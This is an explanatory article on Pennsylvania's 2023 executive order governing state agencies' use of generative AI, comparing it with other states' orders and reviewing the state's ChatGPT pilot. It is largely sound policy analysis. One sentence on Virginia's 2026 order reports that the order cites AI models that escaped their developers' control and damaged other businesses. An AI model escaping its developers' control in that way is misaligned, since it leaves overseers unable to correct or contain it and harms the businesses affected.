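# Pennsylvania's 2023 executive order on generative AI in state government

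## What the September 2023 order says and whom it binds

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed Executive Order 2023-19 on September 20, 2023, to instruct state agencies on their own use of generative artificial intelligence (AI). Such an order needs no vote of the legislature. The order sets ten values that agencies must weigh when they design, buy or use the technology, and it creates an advisory board of twelve officials. It places no duties on the companies that build AI systems.

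Generative AI is software that makes new material, such as a letter, a picture or computer code, in answer to a request in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots run on language models, which learn statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and then build a reply piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. A likely sentence may still be false, so the output needs checking. Public chatbots also send what users type to the companies that run them, so a tax office employee who uses one could disclose taxpayers' private information.

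OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was free and ran in a web browser, so a state employee could use it to draft a letter to a benefit claimant before the state had bought any software or written any policy. Employees were therefore likely to be using generative AI even where governments had not decided what to do about it. At the signing, Shapiro mentioned that Maine had moved to ban AI in its agencies and argued that Pennsylvania would be "left behind" if it did not learn to use the technology, according to the Pittsburgh public radio station WESA. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gov. Shapiro Visits CMU — Birthplace of AI — To Sign Executive Order* records a second argument from the event, that people who use these tools in daily life expect their government to understand them and set sensible limits.

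### How far a governor's order reaches

Pennsylvania's constitution does not mention executive orders. In *Markham v. Wolf* (2018), Justice Todd of the state Supreme Court described the power to issue them as implicit in the governor's office and set out its limits. The case concerned former Governor Tom Wolf's order letting home care workers elect a representative to meet with state officials. Todd borrowed a classification from a 1975 lower court decision, which divided executive orders into ceremonial proclamations, directives to subordinate officials, and orders that carry out an existing statute or constitutional provision. Courts will enforce only the third kind. An order that in substance makes new law is unconstitutional, because lawmaking belongs to the legislature.

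Executive Order 2023-19 appears to be a directive to the governor's subordinates. It invokes the constitution and "other laws of the Commonwealth" but names no statute on AI, and it covers agencies "under the Governor's jurisdiction". An official who ignores it would answer to the governor, but probably not to a court.

The order does not list those agencies. The Pennsylvania Office of General Counsel, whose lawyers represent them, names three dozen bodies, including the State Police and the departments of Human Services, Transportation, Corrections and Revenue. Its list omits the attorney general, the auditor general, the treasury, the legislature and the courts, as well as cities, counties and school districts. It includes the State System of Higher Education, though Shapiro told reporters at the signing that university presidents, like school superintendents, would set their own AI policies.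 He was talking about students and teachers, but the order does not distinguish a state university's teaching from its administration.

The 2023 order binds only agencies and affects private companies only as suppliers to the state. By contrast, Shapiro's data centre order of August 18, 2026, *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), imposes conditions on private developers through state permits and a sales tax exemption.

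Most of the practical work falls to the Office of Administration (OA), which runs personnel and information technology for the rest of the executive branch. According to OA's *Leadership* page, its work covers nearly 80,000 employees under the governor's jurisdiction. Neil Weaver has led it as Secretary of Administration since January 2023.

The order also appears in the Pennsylvania Code, the official compilation of state rules. This is routine, because the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Contents of Pennsylvania Code* requires the Code to include every executive order that is "general and permanent in nature". The Pennsylvania Bulletin, the state's official gazette, published the text on October 14, 2023, with effect from the day of signing. Printing the order beside binding regulations makes it easier to find but, on Todd's account of what courts will enforce, should not make it any more enforceable.

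### Definitions and the ten core values

AGORA's *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the order in full. The order opens with five paragraphs of reasons, one of which states that generative AI "cannot and should never replace human creativity, moral judgment, or lived experiences". No operative clause makes this a rule. For example, nothing in the numbered sections expressly forbids an agency from leaving a post vacant because software now does part of the work.

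Section 1 defines five terms. Generative AI is technology that uses "predictive algorithms to create new content", including audio, code, images, text, simulations and videos. Agencies are those under the governor's jurisdiction. Bias means erroneous or prejudiced assumptions in AI and machine learning processes that may affect what a tool produces. Adaptability is a policy's capacity to keep up with technology, and proportionality means fitting a policy's scale to its users' needs and the risk involved.

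The definition of generative AI leaves out a good deal of software that matters to residents. A program that scores benefit applications for signs of fraud would probably fall outside the agencies' duties, because it sorts people and creates no content. Section 3 partly fills this gap by requiring OA to consider the ten values in all its work on "technologies that enable automated decision-making". However, OA only has to consider the values, and the requirement does not extend to the agency that runs the fraud program.

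The ten values divide the work between agencies and OA as follows.

| Core value | Duty on agencies | Duty on OA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Confirm that the tool produces accurate and verifiable information | Write policies on how to audit and verify outputs |
| Adaptability | Maintain the ability and willingness to respond to shifting risks and opportunities | None specific; the Commonwealth as a whole must invest in research, consult experts and learn from other governments |
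| Employee empowerment | Ensure that employees serve residents better and improve their own skills | Create training, together with the Commonwealth |
| Equity and fairness | Avoid unlawful discrimination and disparate impact; test for bias and protect against it | None specific |
| Innovation | Keep evaluating possible uses and present promising ones to the Board | None specific |
| Mission aligned | Use the technology to serve the agency's core mission and support employees | None specific |
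| Privacy | Avoid harm to users' privacy rights; make sure that training and data entry comply with privacy law | None specific |
| Proportionality | None specific | Write policies that suit the context and do not burden users or agencies needlessly |
| Safety and security | None specific | Lead the work on standards that protect the data the public gives the state |
| Transparency | Ensure transparency and accountability; disclose the use of AI in public-facing services, and any bias testing | None specific |

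It is hard to say how strictly these duties bind agencies, because the wording varies from line to line. Under the sentence that introduces the list, agencies "shall weigh" the design, purchase and use of generative AI on the basis of the values, which suggests that a large gain in speed might make up for a small loss in accuracy. But several of the individual clauses allow no such trade-off. Agencies "shall confirm" accuracy, and their use of the technology "must not adversely affect" privacy rights. The wording is weaker elsewhere, as in the clause that the Commonwealth "should" be a leader in the public sector. A lawyer could defend reading the list either as ten factors to balance or as a set of separate commands. Because there is no route to court, the administration would have to settle the question internally.

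The order does not make clear whether agencies must test AI for bias. The fairness clause names thirteen characteristics, from ancestry and disability to gender expression, and calls for "testing for and protecting against Bias" so that the state's use of AI neither favors nor disadvantages any demographic group. The transparency clause then requires agencies to disclose what bias testing took place, "if any". Those two words would be nearly redundant if the fairness clause made testing compulsory. Read literally, they let an agency satisfy the transparency clause by disclosing that it ran no test, even though it would fall short on fairness. The order sets no testing method and no threshold for an acceptable result. Its definition of bias refers to a system's assumptions, which doesn't quite match the fairness clause's concern with effects on people.

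The duty to disclose is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers public-facing services and the inputs and outputs of datasets. It seems not to cover an internal memo that an employee drafts with a chatbot, even if the memo influences a decision about someone's licence.

### The Governing Board

Section 5 assigns all twelve seats on the Generative AI Governing Board by office. Five go to officials close to the governor: the Chief of Staff, the Director of Digital Strategy, the Chief Transformation and Opportunity Officer, the Secretary of Policy and Planning, and the General Counsel. Five more go to the Secretary of Administration, the Chief Information Officer, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Data Officer, and the Chief Privacy Officer. The last two go to the deputy secretary for procurement at the Department of General Services, which handles state purchasing,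 and the deputy secretary for workforce development at the Department of Labor & Industry. Any member may send a designee.

The board's members manage technology, law, money and policy. The departments of Human Services and Transportation, which deal with a large share of the public, have no seat of their own, and neither do unions, universities, companies or residents.

The Board sits within the Governor's Office and must meet every month. The Secretary of Administration chairs it, with help from an OA special assistant who prepares the agenda and work plan. The order sets no quorum or voting rule and does not require the Board to publish minutes.

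Section 4 gives it seven duties:

1. Make recommendations on agencies' requests to use generative AI, after a review of the tool's bias and security and of whether the proposed use fits the ten values.
2. Develop and recommend procedures for applying the values when agencies buy and introduce tools.
3. Encourage agencies to use generative AI where it improves services, and lead the search for the most efficient uses.
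4. Work with the Department of General Services and OA on purchasing advice that describes problems without prescribing solutions, balances benefits against risks, examines the limits and historical bias of the sources a tool draws on, and keeps competition open to all vendors.
5. Provide recommendations on the uses that agencies request.
6. Engage experts from business and universities.
7. Give labour organisations and other outsiders the opportunity to "receive feedback or submit input".

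The fifth duty repeats the first almost word for word. The official version in the Pennsylvania Code, *Generative AI Governing Board responsibilities*, may explain why. It lists the last three items as sub-points of the purchasing duty, so the repeated item could refer to recommendations made during a purchase. A strict reading would also limit consultation with unions to purchasing. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this limit, and the arrangement may just be a numbering error.

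The Board's seven duties allow it to recommend, encourage, collaborate and consult, but not to decide anything. On the day of the signing, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office promised in *Governor Josh Shapiro Signs Executive Order* that the Board would "oversee" the use of generative AI across the Commonwealth. But the order doesn't give the Board the powers that oversight would normally involve, such as halting a project, demanding documents or overruling an agency.

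The Board's recommendations go to the Office of Administration (OA), whose head, the Secretary of Administration, also chairs the Board. The secretary is unlikely to ignore advice that he or she helped shape, but the arrangement makes the Board less independent. If OA promotes a tool, the official who must hear the Board's doubts about it also runs the Board's meetings. An outside member could have provided some challenge. A union may submit its views under the seventh duty, but it has no vote and no right to a reply.

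The order also does not prioritise any particular uses, such as translation, call centres or permit applications. Agencies must evaluate possible uses "proactively and iteratively" and take the promising ones to the Board, which leads the search for the most efficient uses. The administration therefore chose later which uses to pursue, including the year-long trial of ChatGPT that began in 2024.

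The order creates a duty to engage experts but names no institution. On the day of the signing, the administration announced a partnership with Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society. Within about a month it added a centre at Pennsylvania State University that works on industrial uses of AI. According to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Building on Governor Shapiro's Executive Order*, faculty there would advise on developing, buying and using the technology and help the Board identify possible pilot projects.

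These ties became more formal in 2025, when Carnegie Mellon entered a cooperative agreement for AI advising services. *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, presents the agreement as an expansion of the 2023 partnership into strategy and implementation. The University of Pennsylvania signed the same kind of agreement that October. Mott (2025), in *University of Pennsylvania and Commonwealth of Pennsylvania Sign a Cooperative AI Advising Agreement*, identifies OA as the university's counterpart and says the advice will cover policy, organisational strategy, risk assessment and governance. The universities bring technical knowledge that twelve senior officials are unlikely to have, but they do not act as a check on the state, because the order gives no adviser a vote and obliges nobody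 to follow or publish the advice.

Section 6, which covers employees, requires OA to convene a working group that includes Board members and periodically recommends changes to the state's technology policies. If an agency's leaders ask, the group must also recommend guidelines for that agency's staff. OA must provide "comprehensive training" to employees who use generative AI. It issued a first policy less than a week after the signing and has since replaced it. In his announcement, the governor also promised knowledge certifications for employees and said the administration planned to explore two-year fellowships for graduates, but the order requires neither.

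### One chatbot, from proposal to launch

If the Department of Transportation wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about renewing a driving licence, it must first work out whether the order applies. A chatbot that generates new text counts as generative AI, but one that selects from answers staff wrote in advance probably does not.

If the order applies, the department weighs the plan against the ten values. To check accuracy, staff might ask the chatbot several hundred real questions and compare its answers with the licensing rules. They would also need to know where a licence number goes after a driver types it in, to assess privacy, and whether people whose first language is not English get worse answers, to assess fairness. The order requires the department to consider accuracy, privacy and fairness but doesn't specify how to test for them.

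The department then takes the idea to the Board, as the innovation clause requires. The Board reviews the tool for bias and security, compares the plan with the values, and makes a recommendation to OA. If the department intends to buy the chatbot, the Board's advice is to describe the problem to vendors (too many phone calls about renewals, for example) and let them compete to propose a solution.

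The order does not specify who then approves or rejects the chatbot. It refers to agencies' "requests", which suggests that someone grants them. But no clause requires the department to wait for the Board's recommendation or requires OA to accept it, and none covers what happens if the Board advises against the chatbot and the department still wants it.

Older rules partly fill this gap. The Pennsylvania Code's *Powers and duties* makes OA's technology office responsible for directing technology investments and policy across the governor's agencies, and the Pennsylvania Code's *Responsibilities* has the same office review and approve each agency's technology strategy. OA could therefore very likely stop the chatbot, but it would be relying on general authority over computing. Approving a strategic plan is different from deciding whether one chatbot is accurate and fair enough to use with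 the public.

If OA agrees, the department must disclose at launch that visitors are dealing with AI, along with any bias testing it carried out. OA must train the employees who work with the tool. The order prescribes little after that. The duty to confirm accuracy presumably continues for as long as the chatbot runs, but the order sets no schedule for rechecking it and requires no log of wrong answers or complaint procedure. The order also gives no legal claim to a driver who misses a renewal date because of the chatbot's bad advice, though other laws might.

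### What the text leaves out, and how long it lasts

Apart from the Board's monthly meetings, the order sets almost no dates. OA has no deadline for writing the auditing policy, and agencies have none for proposing uses. The order also provides no money and sets no penalty for agencies that disregard it. No agency has to publish an inventory of its generative AI tools, and neither the Board nor OA has to report to the legislature or the public on what they have reviewed, recommended or rejected. A resident who wants to know which departments use generative AI, and for what, must depend on the disclosures attached to individual services or on what officials choose to release.

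The order's loose wording has some merit, because generative AI changed very quickly after September 2023 and a fixed list of tools or tests from that month would soon have been outdated. The adaptability value supports this approach, and OA can rewrite its policies without a new order from the governor. But a duty to publish a list of uses once a year would not have tied the state to any particular technology, so its absence is more a matter of accountability than of flexibility.

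Under Section 7, outsiders cannot enforce the order, because it creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the Commonwealth, its agencies, officers or employees. Shapiro's data centre order has nearly the same sentence, so this is probably standard drafting rather than a special caution about AI. Section 7 does not cancel rights that people already hold under discrimination, privacy or employment laws. A person harmed by a biased tool would have to sue under one of those laws, and could not base the case on the state's failure to test for bias as the order requires.

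The order took effect the day it was signed and remains in force until a governor amends or rescinds it. Todd called executive orders both strong and fragile because a governor can issue one with a signature and a successor can remove it the same way. The legislature could also override the order with a statute. A change of governor is unlikely soon, since Shapiro won another four-year term on November 3, 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Gov. Josh Shapiro cruises to re-election over Republican challenger Stacy Garrity* (2026).

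## How the order compares with those of other governors

Pennsylvania was among several states that acted early. Between July and early December 2023, eight states published executive orders or policy memos on AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most created a task force or told agencies to study the technology and make recommendations.

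Maine had made the opposite choice in June 2023. The state's information technology office, MaineIT, not the governor, ordered the halt that Shapiro mentioned at the signing. It barred agencies from using generative AI for at least six months while it studied the security risks. A pause like this gives a state time to write rules, but it is hard to enforce when employees can open a free website on their personal phones. Maine's governor has since issued an order on AI too. The National Governors Association's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence* includes Maine among at least fourteen states whose governors did so over about two years.

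### Three orders from September 2023

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on generative AI on September 6, 2023, two weeks before Shapiro. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed a directive on the same day as Shapiro. The table compares the three texts.

| | Pennsylvania | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Generative AI, plus a lighter duty on OA for automated decision-making | Generative AI | All AI |
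| Who leads | A standing board of twelve officials advises OA | Several named agencies, with no central board | Office of Regulatory Management, with the Chief Information Officer |
| Deadlines | None, apart from monthly Board meetings | A series, from 60 days after signing to January 2025 | One: December 15, 2023 |
| Inventory of uses | None | High-risk uses only | None |
| Risk assessment before use | The Board reviews requests for bias, security and fit with the ten values | Guidelines on effects on vulnerable communities must inform each deployment | None yet; the office may recommend approval processes |
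| Public reporting | No reports; agencies disclose AI in public-facing services | Unclassified advice on threats to infrastructure; no public report on agencies' own use | None |
| Role for workers | Labour organisations may submit views to the Board | Agencies consult employees or their organisations on guidelines and pilots | The office studies effects on state jobs, with no duty to consult |

The California and Pennsylvania orders differ most in how each governor tried to get work done. Pennsylvania's order relies on standing values and a standing board, while California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) sets a series of deadlines. Four agencies had 60 days to draft a report on the most promising uses and their risks. Guidelines on purchasing, use and training were due by January 2024, and protected environments for testing tools by March. By July, agencies had to consider pilot projects,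 and the state had to offer its workers training. New contract terms were due by January 2025.

Deadlines make failure easier to see. If California had published no purchasing guidelines by February 2024, a legislator or reporter could have pointed to the missed date. Pennsylvania's OA has no deadline for its auditing policy, so nobody can say it is late. A standing board is more useful later, once the original tasks are finished and the technology has changed. California partly provided for this by telling agencies to review their guidelines periodically, but it let them decide how often.

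California's order also singles out high-risk uses, which it describes as those where generative AI helps make "a consequential decision affecting access to essential goods and services". Each agency had to appoint a senior manager to list its current high-risk uses within 60 days and keep the list up to date. The California Department of Technology holds the inventory, but the order doesn't require the department to publish it. Pennsylvania's order applies the same ten values to a tool that drafts newsletters and one that helps decide a claim for food assistance, though the proportionality value lets OA write stricter rules for the second.

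California's 2023 order went further than Pennsylvania's on worker issues, though neither gives unions a veto. California requires agencies to involve organisations that represent state employees when developing guidelines, reports and training. Agencies also had until January 1, 2025 to set criteria for evaluating how generative AI affects the state workforce. Pennsylvania let labour organisations comment, and only later made a separate agreement with a union.

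California's pilots had to measure whether generative AI improves residents' experience of government services and whether it helps employees do their jobs. Pennsylvania's order doesn't mention pilots, so the administration went beyond what Shapiro had ordered when it decided to run one and measure it.

Virginia's directive, *Recognizing the Risks and Seizing the Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave one office less than three months to recommend standards for agencies, along with plans for schools, job training, economic development and the electricity that AI would need. It told agencies very little about what to do in the meantime, whereas Pennsylvania's order gave agencies principles to apply from the first day, though they were vague.

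### The orders that followed

Youngkin turned the recommendations into rules in January 2024 with Executive Order 30. The law firm Woods Rogers' *Overview of Virginia's AI Executive Order* explains that the new order put into effect policy and technology standards from the state's information technology agency, along with guidelines for schools and universities. It also called for police standards by October 2024. The duties Pennsylvania's order places on agencies would probably not cover police face-matching software.

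Executive Order 30 also created a task force to comment on the standards and on agencies' existing and planned uses of AI. The task force meets at least twice a year, according to the Augusta Free Press. Pennsylvania's Board must meet monthly, which matters if agencies are waiting for advice on particular tools. Youngkin described the Virginia members as leading experts in AI, while state officials hold every seat on Pennsylvania's Board.

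Oregon's order involved more outsiders than Pennsylvania's. Governor Tina Kotek created an AI advisory council on November 28, 2023, chaired by the state's chief information officer and limited to 15 members. Government Technology's *Oregon Executive Order Creates Path for AI Integration in Government* lists specialists in IT, AI, racial justice and cultural change among Kotek's appointments. The leader of each legislative chamber also chooses a member, according to the State of Oregon's *Governor Kotek Establishes Oregon State Government AI Advisory Council*.

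Government Technology's *Oregon Governor* reported that Oregon's council had six months from its first meeting to propose a framework and twelve to finish an action plan. The State of Oregon's *State Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* invited residents, community organisations and public bodies to comment on the council's draft. Pennsylvania's Board has no duty to publish drafts, but it is supposed to vet individual tools, whereas Oregon's council was writing a plan.

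### Do the orders protect civil rights?

Maryland and Washington issued their orders in January 2024. Both stand out in a 2025 review by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, whose policy analyst Madeliene Dwyer compared executive orders from 13 states and Washington, D.C. StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency* reports her finding that governors generally acknowledged AI's potential harms, favoured starting with pilots and put planning ahead of rapid adoption. States mostly wrote their own definitions of AI, and only a few cited the federal one.

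Dwyer also found that only Maryland, Oregon and Washington explicitly named civil rights as a priority. Pennsylvania's order does not use the phrase, but the passage Dwyer quoted from Maryland's order is about harmful bias and the need to avoid "discrimination or disparate impact". Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral does more harm to one group than another. The fairness clause in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania Executive Order 2023-19* (2023) covers both. Its wording is if anything firmer, because it says agencies "shall use" generative AI in a way that avoids the harm, while Maryland's passage tells the state to "take steps to mitigate" the risks.

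Under Pennsylvania's order, agencies must not "unlawfully discriminate against or disparately impact" people. If "unlawfully" applies to both verbs, the clause mostly repeats agencies' existing duties. If it applies only to "discriminate against", agencies must avoid every disparate impact, including those that a court would accept as justified.

Scope probably matters more than vocabulary. Dwyer's main worry was AI that decides who gets benefits and pushes aside the people who need them most. Such a system often only scores or sorts applications, which puts it outside Pennsylvania's fairness clause. Extending the agencies' duties to all AI would fix this, but adding the words "civil rights" would not.

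The Center still held up Pennsylvania's order as worth copying, alongside those of California and Washington. It praised the clause on proportionality, which says that AI policies should not "unnecessarily burden" users or agencies (StateScoop misquotes this as "overly burden"). A rights group has reason to support such a clause, because employees are more likely to ignore rules that make simple tasks tedious.

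Pennsylvania does well on one of Dwyer's seven recommendations, to put senior officials such as chief privacy officers and chief data officers on AI task forces. Both have seats on the Governing Board. Pennsylvania does worse on the recommendation Dwyer considered most important, robust risk management, which includes monitoring a tool before and after launch.

Some states have since passed laws with stronger requirements. The Center for Democracy & Technology reviewed dozens of bills from 2024 and recommended two that passed, New York's SB 7543 and Maryland's SB 818, as examples for other states. Both require impact assessments and reporting. Unlike the governors' orders, these laws stay in force unless a legislature repeals them.

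### Code for America's ratings

Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their digital services, has twice rated every state on its use of AI. Its *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2025) covered leadership and governance, staff training and skills, and technical infrastructure, and placed states in four tiers: Early, Developing, Established and Advanced. Only Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Utah were rated Advanced overall.

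Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) kept those criteria as a measure of "readiness" and added ratings for piloting, implementation and impact. These are the results for the states discussed here.

| State | Readiness 2025 | Readiness 2026 | Piloting 2026 | Implementation 2026 | Impact 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Advanced | Advanced | Established | Established | Established |
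| California | Established | Established | Established | Developing | Developing |
| Maine | Developing | Developing | Developing | Early | Early |
| Maryland | Established | Advanced | Established | Established | Established |
| Massachusetts | Established | Established | Established | Established | Developing |
| Oregon | Developing | Established | Established | Early | Early |
| Virginia | Developing | Developing | Developing | Early | Early |
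| Washington | Established | Advanced | Established | Established | Developing |

Pennsylvania's lead in readiness has narrowed, since eleven states now share the top tier. Ohio, Texas, Utah and Vermont rate higher than Pennsylvania in piloting, but the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Code for America Names Pennsylvania Under Governor Shapiro a National Leader* calls the state "top-rated" in that category. The description is fair for implementation and impact, where Pennsylvania is in the highest group any state reached, though no state reached Advanced.

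The impact rating is the least solid of the four. Code for America found very little public data on what AI projects had achieved, so where data was missing it rated a state's capacity to evaluate impact instead. A state can therefore rate well because it seems able to measure benefits to residents, even if it hasn't shown that residents benefited. Code for America praises Pennsylvania's evaluation of its ChatGPT pilot but warns that careful measurement of pilots doesn't always carry over to systems in wide use.

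Pennsylvania's ratings are also hard to match to the published criteria. A state at the Established tier for implementation keeps an inventory of its working AI systems, and one at the Established tier for impact requires agencies to report regularly on performance. The 2023 order requires neither, so either Pennsylvania earned these ratings through work beyond the order or the raters applied the criteria loosely. There is some sign that they applied them loosely, since the report names Washington, Vermont, Connecticut and New York as examples of how inventories support continuous learning, yet rates all of them except Vermont below Pennsylvania on impact.

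The method probably favours states that publicise their work, because researchers relied on public documents and news coverage, though states could review drafts and offer corrections. The researchers didn't test the tools. Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which sells AI to governments, helped fund the 2025 assessment, although Code for America states that its findings do not necessarily reflect funders' views. The ratings are decent evidence that Pennsylvania has put more organisation and training behind AI than most states, but weak evidence that its tools give residents correct answers.

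The ratings are also a poor guide to how well a governor drafted an order. California's order has firmer deadlines and an inventory, but California rates below Pennsylvania on three of the four measures from 2026.

### Newer orders and roll-outs

By 2026 some governors were using their orders to influence AI companies. Newsom's order of March 2026 does this through state purchasing. According to the governor's announcement, which California Newswire reprinted, it addresses illegal content, biased models and violations of civil rights, and lets the state separate its approval of suppliers from the federal government's if needed. The order also covers agencies' own work. Industry Insider — California lists a new website or app that uses generative AI to help residents reach services, more staff training, and a toolkit to help departments collect less sensitive data. Pennsylvania's 2023 order,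 by contrast, sets no specific conditions for vendors, and its Board recommends how agencies should weigh benefits against risks.

Virginia moved further from the subject of its earlier orders. Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, issued *Executive Order 22* (2026) to hold data centre developers to higher standards and respond to risks from AI companies. The order cites models that escaped their developers' control and damaged other businesses, and creates a rapid-response task force. Its closest counterpart in Pennsylvania is Shapiro's data centre order of August 2026.

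Massachusetts focused on giving its own staff access to generative AI. In February 2026 it decided to offer ChatGPT to about 40,000 executive branch employees, though the number who find it useful could be much smaller.

Federal policy has so far let states make these choices. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 seeks to override many state AI laws, but it directs White House advisers to draft a bill that exempts states' own purchasing and use of AI, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025).

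## The ChatGPT pilot and the union agreement, January 2024 to March 2025

In January 2024 Shapiro and OpenAI announced that the Office of Administration (OA) would try out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's paid version for organisations, with state employees. The Governing Board had recommended the trial, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration and OpenAI Launch First-in-the-Nation Generative AI Pilot*. The Board can only advise, but the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Employee-Centered Approach to Piloting Generative AI* (2024) describes OA as acting "at the direction of the board".

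During the trial, the state barred employees from entering residents' personal information or other sensitive data into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not train its models on what employees typed, and residents would not deal with ChatGPT directly. The tool could still affect residents indirectly, for example through a policy that an employee drafted with it.

OA bought the licences under a directive for small technology trials, which allowed a contract of less than a year at a capped cost. It judged that only one product on the market was suitable, so there was probably little competition for the contract. The state paid $108,000 for licences, training and support (Hakas, *More Pa. government agencies are turning to AI. Critics say that’s risky*), or about $617 per participant.

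### How OA ran the pilot

OA invited all its employees by email and hand-picked a first cohort of volunteers from a range of jobs. They started using ChatGPT in March 2024, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Timeline of AI Milestones*. OA later admitted its remaining volunteers and invited staff from other agencies, making five cohorts in total. By March 2025, 175 employees in 14 agencies had taken part, and 48% of participants had never used ChatGPT before. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) is the main account of the results. It notes that participants were not a representative sample of the workforce and tended to be between 35 and 54 with a postgraduate degree.

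Participants received a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks and another at the end of the pilot. OA collected 599 survey responses, and 136 participants gave direct feedback. All participants could join weekly focus groups, and researchers interviewed some of the first participants one to one.

OpenAI taught some of the workshops, and Carnegie Mellon's Block Center advised throughout. A research team from the state's own digital service, CODE PA, collected and analysed the feedback, so the state was evaluating its own project. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, saw a problem with this. She said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* that no politician enjoys announcing that a pilot was a mistake. But the published report is fairly open about ChatGPT's failures, which makes it more credible.

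OA wanted to know whether the tool helped employees, which uses were worth spreading, and what risks came up. Surveys and focus groups suit those questions quite well, but they are a poor way to measure how much more work people get done.

### What employees did with ChatGPT

Writing and drafting made up 36% of participants' reported uses, research and exploring ideas 27%, and summarising 13%. Coding, spreadsheets and other technical work made up 8%, problem solving 7%, and making images 6%. About 85% of participants described their experience as somewhat or very positive.

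Many of those satisfied users did not use ChatGPT very regularly. The researchers used the exit survey to sort participants into four types.

| Type of user | Share | Pattern of use |
|---|---|---|
| Sporadic, general users | 48% | Used ChatGPT when a need arose, for no particular task |
| Superusers | 30% | Used it consistently for many different tasks |
| Specific, consistent users | 18% | Used it for one or two particular tasks |
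| Non-users | 4% | Never used it, or stopped |

The true share of non-users is probably higher, because employees who gave up on ChatGPT may also have ignored the exit survey. Their absence could make the survey's other results look better too. Job, education and demographic group did not predict which type a person would be.

Participants expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average but later reported using it for half as many. Some forgot about it, including one longtime employee who was comfortable with the job and rarely thought of asking a chatbot. Others were too busy to learn it. One participant compared the training to an Excel course that starts with data analysis before anyone has learned to open a workbook. Employees also hesitated because they weren't sure what they could upload, even though the state had already issued guidance on this.

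Inaccuracy was the most serious barrier. One participant asked for court cases on a legal question and got confident references to cases that did not exist or did not contain the relevant law. More specific prompts did not help, and answers on legal issues were "almost never correct". Another participant asked for sources and received invented links. ChatGPT also had trouble extracting text from PDFs and editing images.

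Writing, brainstorming and summarising topped the lists of both disappointments and successes, perhaps because people did them most often. OpenAI updated ChatGPT during the year, and the results do not cover Deep Research, its feature for longer research tasks. The error reports therefore describe an early version of the technology and are a weak guide to how often newer tools make errors.

### Two projects from the pilot

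State technology contracts required vendors to comply with 93 policies totaling more than 500 pages. Participants used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34. Related work on a security policy gives an idea of the method. An employee asked ChatGPT to draft rules for accounts with special access to computer systems, modeled on federal guidance, then compared the draft with the state's existing policy and added some points that the state's version lacked. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool because the employee could check the draft against a trusted text.

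Cutting 93 policies to 34 is a 63% reduction, which fits Shapiro's statement that the pilot helped cut the number by 60%. The reduction in length is less certain because the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Empowering Pennsylvania’s Workforce with Generative AI*, an entry for a technology award, describes a cut from over 500 pages to around 200 as a goal.

The second project came from human resources, where staff must assign each job an official classification. An employee built a custom version of ChatGPT that could evaluate 3,600 position descriptions to answer a classification question. Alongside this example, the report cites a participant who described asking the tool for suggestions, challenging its reasoning, and then consulting colleagues before deciding.

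Shapiro credited the pilot with taking 30 days off the time needed to bring in a new employee. OA credited it with less, reporting that average hiring time fell from 90 days to 58 under a broader initiative to which the classification work contributed. Neither Shapiro nor OA separated ChatGPT's effect from that of the other changes.

### Did ChatGPT save 95 minutes a day?

The pilot's best-known result is an average saving of 95 minutes a day, which participants estimated themselves in the exit survey. They also estimated that they spent an average of 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT. To estimate the time saved, employees had to guess how long their work would have taken without the tool. That may be easy for a routine email, but it's much harder for a project they would not otherwise have attempted.

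A few large answers can also raise an average. During the first phase, when the average estimate was 105 minutes, one participant claimed to have saved 240 minutes on a single task and another 300. A group who used ChatGPT for coding reported 42 minutes. The main report gives no median alongside the 95-minute average, so readers cannot tell what a typical participant estimated.

The pilot also had no comparison group. OA could easily have formed one from the volunteers who had to wait for access after the first cohort started, since they were just as willing to try ChatGPT. Researchers could have given both groups the same tasks, timed their work and had someone grade the results without knowing who had used the tool.

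Official statements differ on which days the estimate covers. On March 21, 2025, when Shapiro presented the results, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI* gave the saving as 95 minutes "per day". A week later, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *ICYMI* gave it as 95 minutes "on days they used generative AI", as does OA's award entry. That September, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Positions Pennsylvania as a National Leader in Responsible AI* again gave it as "per day". The estimate more plausibly covers only days of use, since OA ran the survey and nearly half of the participants used ChatGPT only sporadically.

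The difference affects the weekly total. StateScoop's *Pennsylvania expanded generative AI to 3,000 employees, with thousands more in training* converted the estimate to about eight hours a week, which is right only for someone who uses ChatGPT on all five workdays. Whether participants had already subtracted the 35 minutes they spent using the tool is also unclear. The table shows the weekly saving under each reading.

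| Days of use per week | 95 minutes is the net saving | 35 minutes must still come off |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 7 hours 55 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two | 3 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| One | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1 hour |

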